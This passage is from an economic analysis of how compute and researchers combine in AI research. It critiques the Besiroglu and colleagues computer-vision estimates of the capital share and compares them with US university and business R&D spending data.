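MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes the cost of Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's total covers only compute services from outside suppliers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios from work by Morrison and colleagues on OLMo 3, an open family of language models.

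These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, a final run with 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the operations.

It has also become harder to say which compute belongs to a final run. Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Developers now use a lot of compute to generate training data with existing models, or to train a small model on a larger one's answers. Researchers can choose whether to count the larger model's compute in the small model's total, and those who choose differently would get different values of K for the same product.

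### When the omission biases β

Leaving out 90% of the compute may not bias the estimate of β. Let F be the compute in the final run and K the total. If K is always ten times F, then K^β = 10^β F^β. The factor 10^β becomes part of the constant B, and a regression on F gives the correct β. The ratio can change from year to year, as long as it is the same for all teams in a given year, because Besiroglu and colleagues compare models with others from the same year.

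The estimate of β is biased when the ratio of K to F depends on the size of the run. If K is proportional to F^m, a regression on F yields βm instead of β. The table shows the effect when the true β is 0.2 and γ is correctly estimated at 0.4.

| Growth in total compute when the final run grows tenfold | m | Estimated β | Implied capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.70 | 0.14 | 26% |
| 10-fold | 1.00 | 0.20 | 33% |
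| 20-fold | 1.30 | 0.26 | 39% |

Besiroglu and colleagues say they don't know whether larger runs involve proportionally more compute for choosing settings. Denain and Wu give a reason to expect that they do. Companies at the frontier have to find out for themselves which ideas work, while companies behind them can learn from publications, rumours and the leaders' models. Frontier companies also have the largest final runs, so m would be above 1 and the estimated β would be too high. MiniMax's ratio fits this account but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

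Random differences between teams can also affect the estimate of β. Besiroglu and colleagues expect them to lower it, which would happen if each team had a fixed compute budget and divided it more or less arbitrarily between trials and the final run. If teams instead chose the size of the final run first and then ran as many trials as they needed, the estimate would be less precise but not systematically too low.

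Using final training runs to measure K is most misleading when someone follows a single lab over time. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so this measure would show OpenAI's compute falling. Yet Epoch AI, relying on press projections, estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Selection may also distort β. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that authors are more likely to report their compute when they used a lot of it, and that teams with large runs use their chips more carefully. Both would make compute look more productive than it is. But the same care may also show up in the measure of researchers' skill and raise γ, so the estimated capital share could be too high or too low.

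### Counting researchers

The simplest measure of L is headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Total staff includes people who do no research, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. Headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as someone who has led the field for a decade.

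For published papers, the closest measure of researcher input is the number of authors. It is available for every paper, but it ignores how long each person worked, so a student who spent two years on a project counts the same as a colleague who gave brief advice.

Wages, which Bloom and colleagues rely on, give more weight to people whom employers value more, and they suit the capital-share formula because it compares amounts of spending. But the pay of individual authors is rarely public, and universities and companies may pay very different amounts for the same skill. When companies compete for a few famous people, pay can also double without anyone becoming better at research.

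Citation records are public and cover individual researchers. A common summary is the h-index, which is 20 for someone who has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The h-index works badly for newcomers because citations take years to accumulate. That is a serious weakness in machine learning, a young field where junior researchers do much of the important work.

### The human-capital network

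Besiroglu and colleagues wanted a single number for a team's human capital, the economists' term for the quality and quantity of its research input. They assembled data on 49,251 machine-learning papers and trained a neural network to predict each paper's citation count and the prestige of the journal or conference that published it.

The network's inputs describe the team as it stood when the paper came out. They include each author's h-index, publications and citations over four years, the ranking of the author's institution, and the institutions' research grants over five years. They also include the number of authors and whether they work in universities, government or companies. For papers with more than 20 authors, the network uses the first 15 and the last 5, because supervisors usually come last. The paper's appendix gives the number of inputs as 269 in one place and 179 in another.

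Fifteen blocks of layers, each with 2,048 or 4,096 units, process these inputs and feed into a single unit, the bottleneck. All the network's information about the team must pass through this unit as one number, which Besiroglu and colleagues take as the team's human capital. The network then adds the publication date and calculates each prediction as a linear function, so it can only multiply the human-capital number by a constant and add another constant.

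The linear outputs make the number interpretable. With more complicated layers after the bottleneck, training could produce a number whose first digits stood for, say, the authors' fame and whose later digits stood for the size of their grants. With linear outputs, a change in the number has to shift each prediction by a proportional amount, so the number must rank teams on one scale that works for all the outcomes.

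The network also avoids a circularity because it uses only information from before publication. People cite a vision model partly because it is accurate, so a measure of skill based on the paper's own later citations would partly reflect accuracy, the output that the regression is meant to explain. Besiroglu and colleagues also removed the papers in their computer-vision sample from the network's training data.

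They tested the network on 4,081 randomly chosen papers not used in training. Its human-capital number explained more than 55% of the variation in each outcome, roughly four to five times as much as the h-index, past citations or past publications. That comparison favours the network, which has far more information, so they also gave the same inputs to a lasso, a form of linear regression that drops unhelpful variables. The network's mean squared error was at least 40% lower than the lasso's for every outcome. The network also remained informative for 1,230 test papers on which no author had more than two earlier publications, while most of the usual measures had little or no predictive power for them. The evidence on journal quality is thinner because only 1,312 of the 4,081 papers had a known journal score.

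The network predicts citations well in the test, but a paper from a top-ranked institution may attract citations whatever its merit. Rich institutions also tend to have more chips for experiments, and the compute data don't include these chips. Some of the apparent skill may therefore be the effect of unrecorded compute, in which case γ is too high and the capital share is too low.

A deeper difficulty is that human capital has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, and the estimate of γ depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that β is 0.2 and γ is 0.4 on the proper scale, so that the capital share is 33%. If the network's output were the square of the proper measure, the regression would give a γ of 0.2 and a capital share of 50%. If it were the square root, γ would be 0.8 and the capital share 20%. All three measures rank the teams in the same order. Training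 the network to predict citations fixes the scale in terms of citations, but it doesn't ensure that twice as much human capital costs twice as much in wages, as the capital-share formula requires.

### One index of research effort

Researchers who study whole companies often want a single growth rate for everything that goes into research. Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort, R, as a product of three inputs: researchers (L), experimental compute (E) and inference compute for research (I), which runs finished AI systems as they help with the work. Growth in R is a weighted average,

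growth in R = s₁ × growth in L + s₂ × growth in E + s₃ × growth in I,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of spending on each input, and growth means the change in the natural logarithm.

As with the capital share, a lab that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues define R so that doubling all three inputs doubles it, so the elasticities add up to 1 and therefore equal the spending shares. This still allows for diminishing returns, because doubling R may produce less than twice as much new knowledge. If a lab misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares reflect its beliefs about their worth, which may still be informative.

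An imaginary lab's compute grows fourfold in one year. This matches Epoch AI's rough estimate of the growth in OpenAI's total computing power in both 2024 and 2025. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Share of spending | Growth in quantity | Change in price | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 40% | 2.5-fold | +20% | 3-fold |
| Experimental compute | 50% | 4-fold | −25% | 3-fold |
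| Inference compute for research | 10% | 4-fold | −25% | 3-fold |

The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92 and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 1.39 = 1.20, which corresponds to a 3.3-fold rise in research effort. Spending shares stay the same here because spending on every input triples. When shares change, economists usually average their values at the start and end of the period.

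An outsider who knows only that total spending tripled has to deflate it, or remove the effect of price changes, to measure the increase in effort. Deflating by wages alone, which rose, gives a 2.5-fold increase, while deflating by compute prices alone, which fell, gives a fourfold increase. The correct increase, 3.3-fold, requires a price index that weights wages at 40% and compute at 60%, so the outsider also needs to know the spending shares.

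The choice of deflator can change a study's conclusion. If algorithmic efficiency tripled in the same year, and growth was otherwise steady, the returns to research effort would be 1.2 with the wage deflator, 0.9 with the mixed index and 0.8 with the compute deflator. Only the wage deflator gives returns above 1, the threshold for self-acceleration under full automation.

Compute prices are hard to measure. Denain and Wu assume that a chip runs 53% faster when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Compute has therefore become cheaper for labs that can train with the less precise numbers than for labs that can't, even if they all pay the same rent per chip. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no existing price index suits AI research and ask companies to construct their own.

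In their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that researchers and experimental compute both grow about threefold a year. Because the two inputs grow at the same rate, the calculation doesn't need spending shares to weight them. They leave out growth in inference compute because they assume its share of spending is still small.

### What labs do not publish

| Quantity | What outsiders have |
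|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Estimates of total staff, with no breakdown by role or seniority |
| Experimental compute | Estimated spending for a few companies, mostly for a single year |
| Inference compute for research | No figures for its amount or its share of spending |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Scarce and uncertain estimates |
| Research spending over time | Partial figures, with no suitable price index |

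Even a company's total compute usually has to be inferred. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's from the data centre power capacity that the company had disclosed. For Anthropic, Epoch AI couldn't separate staff costs from other spending, so the weight on researchers is unknown. Whitfill and Wu also had little data to draw on when they assembled a dataset on four AI labs to test whether compute can replace researchers.

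Stock-market filings have been the best source of spending data so far, according to Denain and Wu. For published research, Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks authors to state their compute use consistently, partly so that others can separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

### When compute does the work of researchers

Inference compute was probably a negligible research input until AI systems could write and run code by themselves. In July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The effect on research effort depends on the size of that share, which OpenAI's statement doesn't give. If the company's other inputs and prices stayed the same, a rise in coding inference from 0.01% to 1% of research spending would increase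 research effort, as measured by the index, by about 2%, while a rise from 0.1% to 10% would increase it by about 26%.

Counting operations is also less informative for this input. A new model may do twice as much useful research as the old one on the same chips, just as one scientist may achieve twice as much as another in the same office. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply inference compute by a factor that rises with the model's capabilities to estimate the number of "effective researchers". As with human capital, the scale of this adjustment is uncertain.

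The capital share also depends on how one classifies the chips that do researchers' work. In the imaginary lab above, the capital share is 60% if inference counts as capital and 50% if it counts as labour. Suppose the lab then replaces half its researchers with AI systems at the same total cost, so that people take 20% of the budget, experiments 50% and inference 30%. The capital share then rises to 80% under the first definition but stays at 50% under the second.

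## Estimating the function from computer-vision papers

Besiroglu and colleagues studied models published between 2012 and 2021, before AI systems could do much of a researcher's job. People did the research with compute as their equipment, so K and L are easier to tell apart in these data than in a lab's 2026 accounts.

Each model performs one of two tasks. In image classification on ImageNet, the model trains on 1.28 million labelled examples, then decides which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph shows. In object detection on Microsoft COCO, which has 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images, the model finds and labels the separate objects in a scene. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to cover more fields, but many papers don't report how much compute they used, and some tasks, such as summarising a text, have no single correct answer and so no objective score.

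They started from 46 publications in an earlier dataset, searched for more, and recorded the best-performing model in each. This gave them 151 models, or 148 according to an appendix. Their regressions use 136, of which 96 classify images and 40 detect objects.

### Comparing papers from the same year

Dividing the idea production function by A and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log(Ȧ/A) = log B + (θ − 1) log A + β log K + γ log L.

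A regression can now estimate the exponents as slopes. For each paper, Ȧ/A is the model's gain over the baseline, K is the compute used in the final training run, and L is the team's human-capital score.

The difficulty is A, which nobody observes. Shared knowledge and training compute both grew quickly over the decade, so a regression that ignored A would credit compute with progress that came from better methods. Besiroglu and colleagues deal with this by giving each year its own constant. Because knowledge is nonrival, all teams that publish in the same year draw on the same stock, and the terms in B and A have the same value for all of them. Subtracting the equation for one paper from the equation for another paper of the same year removes both terms. If g stands for Ȧ/A and the papers are 1 and 2, this leaves

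log(g₁/g₂) = β log(K₁/K₂) + γ log(L₁/L₂),

plus luck and a few other differences between the papers.

For example, suppose that two equally skilled teams publish in the same year and the baseline model has an accuracy of 76%. One team reaches 78%, which counts as growth in knowledge of 0.113. The other team uses ten times as much compute. If β is 0.145, its growth is 10^0.145, or about 1.4, times as large. That is growth of 0.158, which brings its model to 78.8%.

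The subtraction also removes θ, so any growth forecast based on the study has to take θ from elsewhere.

The method assumes that all teams share their knowledge. Besiroglu and colleagues think this is reasonable for machine learning, where researchers post papers and code online and build on common software. If the most skilled teams keep some knowledge secret, the regression will attribute the effect of that knowledge to their skill, making the estimate of γ too high and the capital share too low. But if the secretive teams are company labs with large computer clusters, the estimate of β will be too high.

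Two further variables control for whether a paper's model trained on extra images and whether it re-implements earlier work.

Half the versions of the regression also include a time trend, which is puzzling because separate constants for each year should already absorb any change from one year to the next. In image classification, the estimated trend is 0.051 a year with a standard error of 0.014. Differences in date within single years could hardly produce such a precise estimate, so the regression may rely partly on comparisons between years. If it does, some shared progress could still affect β.

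### The elasticities and the capital share

The table gives the preprint's estimates, with standard errors in brackets. Research Professional News (2024) presented the published version as evidence that AI could make research much more efficient.

| Sample | Trend included | β (compute) | γ (researchers) | Capital share | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (96) | No | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) | 31% | 19% to 46% |
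| Image classification (96) | Yes | 0.140 (0.029) | 0.350 (0.085) | 29% | 19% to 40% |
| Object detection (40) | No | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) | 41% | 20% to 67% |
| Object detection (40) | Yes | 0.253 (0.090) | 0.319 (0.158) | 44% | 23% to 68% |
| Pooled (136) | No | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) | 34% | 23% to 48% |
| Pooled (136) | Yes | 0.176 (0.017) | 0.298 (0.076) | 37% | 27% to 48% |

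Each share is β/(β + γ). For the first pooled version, this is 0.145/(0.145 + 0.278), or 34%. The shares range from 29% (0.140/0.490) to 44% (0.253/0.572).

These two numbers are the ends of the range of point estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues report, so the range understates the uncertainty. The intervals in the last column are based on the standard errors and the assumption that the errors in β and γ are unrelated. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated their own intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data. They found that the capital share is above 15% at the 5% significance level in every version. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that the share is not tiny, but they are not precise enough to distinguish 25% from 45%.

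Besiroglu and colleagues prefer the pooled estimates, which use more data and are more precise. A statistical test also supported using one equation for both tasks rather than two separate ones. But with only 40 papers on object detection, a real difference between the tasks would be hard to detect. The estimate of β for object detection is more than twice the one for image classification, yet the gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

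In the pooled version without a trend, doubling a project's compute increases its contribution to knowledge by 11%. Doubling its human capital increases it by 21%, and doubling both increases it by 34%. In Besiroglu and colleagues' raw data, however, accuracy follows compute much more closely than it follows human capital. This can happen if teams differ far less in skill than in compute. In image classification, the largest training runs used about 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so even a β of 0.111 implies a 2.8-fold difference in the knowledge they produce.

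These elasticities describe single projects, while K and L in a growth model are totals for a whole field. If every lab doubled its compute at once, some would duplicate others' discoveries, so the field might gain less than 11%. A comparison between projects can't detect this duplication. The capital share would still be right if duplication reduced β and γ in the same proportion.

### Dropping papers and changing the time window

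In some well-known studies, removing less than 1% of the data reverses the result. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Broderick and colleagues on this problem, and they tested how much their own estimates changed when they left out a few papers. For object detection, they repeated the regression for all 9,880 ways of leaving out three papers. For image classification and the pooled sample, they tried a million random selections of five papers to leave out. Most estimates stayed close to the originals.

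The check covers every possible set of five papers only for object detection. A million draws cover 1.6% of the possible sets in image classification and 0.3% in the pooled sample, so they would probably miss the five most influential papers. Searching for them directly would be a stricter test.

They also varied the length of the period within which papers count as contemporaries. A shorter period makes it more plausible that all the papers in it share the same knowledge, but leaves fewer papers to compare. The table shows the pooled results.

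| Window | β, no trend | γ, no trend | Capital share, no trend | Capital share with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.150 | 0.294 | 34% | 32% |
| 12 months | 0.132 | 0.245 | 35% | 35% |
| 18 months | 0.142 | 0.218 | 39% | 41% |

The 12-month row should match the main estimates because both use yearly windows, but its β and γ are lower, and the preprint doesn't explain why. The capital share hardly changes because both elasticities fall by about the same proportion.

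If the separate tasks are included, the shares range from 28% to 46%, so the choice of window doesn't overturn the result. But in image classification without a trend, β rises from 0.099 with a 6-month window to 0.155 with an 18-month one. Shared progress could explain this rise, because the later papers in a long window have both better methods and more compute.

### Larger training runs or new ideas

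Neither check addresses the more basic problem that the regression counts a gain in accuracy as new knowledge even when a team achieved it just by training a larger version of a published design.

An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that researchers contribute no new ideas and all teams use the same method. Suppose also that the baseline model has an accuracy of 75%, and that every tenfold increase in compute raises the ratio of right to wrong answers by 50%.

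| Compute relative to the baseline model | Accuracy | Measured growth in knowledge | β implied by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 81.8% | 0.41 | |
| 100 times | 87.1% | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 times | 91.0% | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 times | 93.8% | 1.62 | 0.12 |

A regression on such data would find a positive β, and the values in the last column are similar to the published estimates. The values in the column don't depend on how well the method scales. If each tenfold increase in compute raised the ratio by 10% instead of 50%, all the measured growth rates would shrink by the same factor and β would be the same. A β of 0.145 is therefore not in itself evidence that compute helps people find new ideas.

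Besiroglu and colleagues support their equation by noting that it agrees with experiments on how error falls with compute. But those experiments typically train versions of one design at different sizes, which is the case in the table. The variable for re-implementations helps only a little, because it allows those papers to have larger or smaller gains on average but doesn't separate the effect of scale from the effect of ideas in the other papers.

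One of them also worked on a study of the same benchmark that does try to separate the two. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided the progress on ImageNet between better algorithms, more compute and more data. They used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every possible order of adding them. They found that algorithms and compute were about equally important. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives their estimated shares as 25% to 70% for algorithms, 30% to 55% for compute and 10% to 30% for data. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that new methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

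Roughly a third to a half of the decade's progress came from scaling. Scaling may explain a larger share of the differences among papers from the same year, because they have more similar methods available while their compute still varies enormously.

The estimated β combines gains from larger training runs with gains from better methods, and only the second kind clearly fits the role of A in a growth model. Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to know. A larger training run that gives a biologist an accurate model of protein structure is a real achievement. The trained network is also nonrival, since anyone with a copy can use it, and vision researchers often build on networks that others have trained. In that sense, a gain from scale adds to A like any other. But a team that applies the same method to a different problem has to pay for the compute again, whereas a better method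 would have made that problem cheaper too.

### Why some projects get more compute

Strong teams raise more money and work at institutions with larger clusters, so compute was not randomly assigned across these teams. If the human-capital score misses part of their skill, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the effect of that skill.

Besiroglu and colleagues guard against this mainly by including the score in the regression, which then compares teams of similar measured skill. Because the score takes account of research grants and institutional rankings, it should also capture some of the difference between rich and poor institutions.

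However, the score describes the team, not the idea. A lab with two projects will usually give more compute to the one that did better in early trials. Suppose labs double a project's compute when its idea is good enough to produce a 10% larger gain. If such decisions explained a quarter of the variation in compute among comparable teams, the estimate of β would be too high by about 0.034. The true pooled value would then be 0.111 instead of 0.145, and the capital share would be 29% instead of 34%. The bias could also go the other way, since a team short of ideas may use a larger training run to improve accuracy.

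Following the same organisations over time removes any lasting differences in skill between them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, do this with 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving each company its own constant. They relate compute per researcher to the price of labour relative to compute, so they don't need to measure output and can't confuse scaling with discovery. Their design tests only how readily compute replaces researchers, because estimating β and γ would require a measure of output.

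Whitfill and Wu's data on inputs are also much coarser. They assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. They acknowledge that the direction of cause and effect remains a problem, because a company chooses its compute and its staff together.

### Which projects enter the data

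Besiroglu and colleagues expect that excluding papers that don't report their compute biases β upward only slightly. They point out that leading conferences require or encourage authors to describe their hardware, and that most teams train with similar open-source software, so efficiency should not vary much. The conference checklist they cite dates from 2021, the last year of their sample, so it can't have had much influence on the earlier papers.

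Selection could also make the estimate of β too low. If authors mainly report compute for cutting-edge models, a model trained with little compute enters the data only when it does unusually well, while one trained with a lot of compute can enter with an ordinary result. Low-compute projects will then look better than they are, and the measured benefit of compute will shrink.

Taking logarithms has the same effect. A model that falls below the baseline has negative growth in knowledge, and a negative number has no logarithm, so the equation can't include it. If projects with little compute fail more often, the low-compute projects that remain are the lucky ones. The selection bias could therefore go in either direction.

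### Noise in both inputs

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that their estimates of β, and hence of capital intensity, may be too low because random errors in an input lower its estimated elasticity. They are right about compute, but the capital share also depends on γ, and the human-capital score is probably noisier because it doesn't account for how long each author worked on the project.

Suppose that 94% of the measured variation in compute is real, but only 60% of the measured variation in human capital is. If the inputs are otherwise unrelated, the true pooled β is 0.145/0.94, or 0.154, and the true γ is 0.278/0.60, or 0.463. The capital share is then 25%, even though both elasticities are higher than the published ones.

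Skilled teams tend to have more compute, which makes the problem worse. When the score misses some of a team's skill, compute picks up part of the effect of that skill. Noise in L therefore raises the estimate of β and lowers that of γ, so it is not a reason to treat the published share as a cautious lower bound.

### A score without a unit

Human capital has no natural unit, so the published share is uncertain too. Suppose the researcher input that matters for discovery, and that labs pay for, is L = S^m, where S is the network's score. The regression estimates the exponent on S as 0.278 in the pooled version without a trend, so the exponent on L is 0.278/m.

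| True researcher input | γ | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the score | 0.556 | 21% |
| The score itself | 0.278 | 34% |
| Square of the score | 0.139 | 51% |

All three versions fit the accuracy data equally well, so no amount of further data on vision models would show which is right.

If citations are a fair measure of research input, the network's linear outputs rule out squares and square roots. But a linear equation also includes a constant, so adding 10 to every team's score would change γ without changing the predicted citations. γ would change because the regression depends on ratios between scores. If two teams score 10 and 20, the second has twice the human capital of the first, and a γ of 0.278 means that it produces 21% more knowledge. If they score 20 and 30, the second has only 1.5 times as much, so the same 21% requires a γ of 0.475, which lowers the capital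 share to 23%. Subtracting 5 from the original scores would raise the share to 45%.

The published range of 29% to 44% is based on the assumption that the score's scale is correct. The alternative scales in these examples produce a wider range than the six versions of the regression. Data on pay could show which scale to use. If teams with twice the score cost twice as much to employ, the score can be used unchanged in the capital-share formula. If they cost four times as much, the square of the score is the better measure.

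### Taking the share from industry accounts

One can avoid all these problems by reversing the procedure of Besiroglu and colleagues, who estimate elasticities and infer from them how labs should spend their money. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, infer the elasticity from spending instead. They assume constant returns, which means that β and γ add up to 1, so β is the share of an industry's value added that does not go to employees. In US statistics, this share is about 0.45 for the whole economy and 0.20 for research and development organisations.

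They then tested the exponent of 0.20 against the history of AI, using the total stock of US computing power as K and the number of people in computing occupations as L. They fitted only the overall level of the curve. Computing power doubled about every two years, and the output of papers and patents doubled about every ten years, roughly as an exponent of 0.20 would predict. The model explains 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents.

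It fits benchmarks less well. For image classification it explains 66% of the variation, with only 12 observations. The benchmark measures generally double every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing power has grown, though their main calculation holds it constant. As evidence, they cite the ratio of chipmaker Nvidia's revenue to US investment in computer equipment, which rose from 3% in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

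A capital share of 20% is well below the range from the vision papers, but it doesn't refute that range. The statistics cover research organisations of all kinds, few of which train neural networks. They also measure value added, which excludes services that a company buys from others, so a lab that rents its chips from a cloud provider would show very little capital, however much compute it used. The good fit to papers and patents is weak support for 20% in particular, because most of these series rise steadily and several decades of such data can't rule out similar values.

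### How to do it better now

A better study would assign compute and researchers to projects at random. Cunningham and colleagues rank this experiment first on their wish list for measuring how the two inputs combine, but note that it would be expensive. The vision data give an idea of how large it would have to be. The fit of the image-classification regression implies that the log gains of projects with equal inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The table shows how many projects a lab would need in each of two groups, one with normal compute and one with more, to have an 80% chance of detecting a β of 0.145.

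| Compute of the second group | Expected increase in gains | Projects per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 11% | about 250 |
| 4 times normal | 22% | about 62 |
| 10 times normal | 40% | about 23 |

Few labs could run 500 comparable projects, but a lab could conceivably run 46 with a large difference in compute, particularly if it randomises only among projects it considers equally promising. It would also have to vary the number of researchers to estimate γ.

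Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people in such an experiment. Copies of one model are equally skilled, so more skilled teams could not end up with more compute. Researcher input would also have a natural unit, because doubling the number of copies, each with the same time to work, exactly doubles the input. However, the resulting γ would describe AI researchers and might not apply to people, who differ from each other and so duplicate less of each other's work.

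Even with random assignment, the lab would have to retrain each project's method at several fixed compute budgets to separate discovery from scaling. A method that outperforms the old one at the same budget is an advance, and the results at different budgets would show whether the advantage grows with scale. The lab would also need to list all projects at the start and count the compute for every trial, so that failures and preliminary experiments stay in the data.

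Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest proposal is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The pooled vision estimates predict answers of 21%, 11% and 34%. If managers answered 10%, 20% and 32% instead, γ would be 0.14 and β 0.26, for a capital share of 66%. Managers may misjudge what they would do with more resources, but they know about the failed projects and preliminary runs that never appear in papers.

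Labs could also publish their spending on each input. If a lab minimises its costs, its capital share should match the β/(β + γ) that an experiment finds. A large gap would mean either that the lab divides its budget badly or that the experiment measured the wrong output.

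## Comparing AI research with conventional research

The computer-vision papers imply that a lab should put 29% to 44% of its research budget into compute. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that AI research is "notably more capital-intensive" than conventional research, by a factor of roughly five. Their figures for conventional research come mainly from American universities' spending on equipment. These figures are convenient because the US government publishes them every year, but they are hard to compare with a share derived from elasticities.

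### Research equipment at universities

Besiroglu and colleagues report that equipment and software have made up about 4% of US universities' direct research spending since 2010. They put the 2020 share at 6% across science and engineering, and much higher in the laboratory sciences. Their data come from an annual survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency. The latest survey covers the 2024 financial year. The newer shares in the table are the equipment spending in NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures* divided by the totals in its *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

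| Field | Share in the preprint | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 4% | 3.1% |
| Science and engineering | 6% | 3.2% |
| Chemistry | 14% | 8.3% |
| Physics | 15% | 7.7% |
| Materials science | 15% | 7.1% |
| Branches of engineering | 7% to 11% | 2.8% to 8.7% |
| Computer science | not given | 4.1% |

The newer shares for the laboratory sciences are about half the older ones. Definitions may explain part of the gap. The preprint describes its shares as fractions of direct spending in one place and of total spending in another, and direct spending excludes overheads. But excluding overheads would double the 2024 shares only if overheads made up half of all research spending, so something else probably contributes. If the newer figures are right, AI differs from the laboratory sciences more than Besiroglu and colleagues thought.

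Both sets of figures miss some capital. Universities count instruments as equipment only above a minimum price, and treat cheaper ones as supplies. The survey also covers only what universities spend themselves (NCSES, 2025). A physicist may depend on a machine like the Diamond Light Source, but its cost doesn't appear in their university's equipment budget if another organisation owns it.

Much academic AI research takes place in computer science departments, but their equipment share, the measure of capital intensity that Besiroglu and colleagues apply to conventional research, is half that of chemistry. Some of their work needs little computing, and the equipment figure excludes chips rented from cloud providers. Academic computer science may be becoming more capital-intensive, however. Equipment spending rose by 21% in computer science and by 11% overall from the 2023 levels in NCSES's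 *Higher education R&D expenditures for equipment, by R&D field, source of funds*.

### Purchases and yearly cost

The capital share in an idea production function depends on what it costs to use capital for a year. For a lab that rents, this is the rent. For a lab that owns equipment worth V,

yearly cost = (δ + i)V, but yearly purchases = (δ + g)V.

Here δ is the fraction of its value the equipment loses each year, i is the return the money could have earned elsewhere, and g is the growth rate of the lab's stock of equipment. Purchases equal the yearly cost only if the stock grows at rate i.

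For a university, the error is probably small. If δ is 15%, i is 5% and g is 3%, purchases are 18% of the equipment's value and the true yearly cost is 20%. The error would be much larger for an AI company that bought its own chips and doubled its stock every year. With δ at 30% and i at 10%, its purchases would be 130% of the chips' value, over three times the true yearly cost of 40%. Comparing a fast-growing company's chip purchases with its wage bill can therefore make it look far more capital-intensive than it is.

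### Research in companies

Universities are also an odd benchmark because they do only a small part of US research. Companies performed $722 billion of the $937 billion of US R&D in 2023 (NCSES, *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*; NCSES, *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*). The capital-share formula assumes that whoever does the research chooses the cheapest mix of people and equipment, and companies have a stronger reason than universities to do so. The table groups the costs of research that companies paid for themselves, using data from NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*.

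| Type of cost, 2023 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Pay, including stock and temporary staff | 450.1 |
| Depreciation | 24.1 |
| Equipment charged to the year of purchase | 11.1 |
| Leased facilities and equipment | 11.0 |
| Other purchased services | 20.4 |
| Materials, contract research, licences and joint projects | 86.2 |
| All other costs | 77.9 |
| Total | 680.8 |

Depreciation, equipment and leases add up to $46 billion, or 7% of the total. But capital and people are the only inputs in the idea production function that a lab pays for, so the better comparison leaves out materials and other costs. Capital is then 9% of what companies spend on the two.

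This figure is somewhat too low because depreciation leaves out the return i. NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024) explains that research expense includes the depreciation of long-lived assets but not their purchase. Companies bought $38 billion of such assets for research in 2023. Counting these purchases instead of depreciation raises the share from 9% to 12%.

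Rented computing is harder to classify because a company could record its cloud bill as a lease or as a purchased service. Counting all purchased services as capital, in addition to the original $46 billion, gives a capital share of 13%. Adding "all other costs" gives 24%, which is still below the lowest estimate from the vision papers. NCSES puts the relative standard error of this spending total at 0.29%, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from how companies classify their costs rather than from sampling.

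The business figures already include some AI research. NCSES estimates that companies spent $62 billion of their own money on in-house AI research in 2023, about a tenth of their spending on all the research they both funded and carried out. More than half of the $62 billion estimate rests on adjustments for missing answers. If two thirds of the $62 billion had gone to compute, those $42 billion would leave only about $4 billion of capital costs for all other business research. Drug companies and carmakers surely used more than that, so either companies recorded much of their compute under other headings, or most of what they call AI research needs far less compute than the work of the leading labs.

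Czarnitzki and colleagues, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, studied conventional research with nearly the same method as the vision study. They fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to Belgian firms and found a capital share in research of less than 15%. This estimate is useful support because it doesn't depend on how accountants classify purchases. Douglas and Verstyuk's figure from US national accounts is higher, at 20%, but it includes profit.

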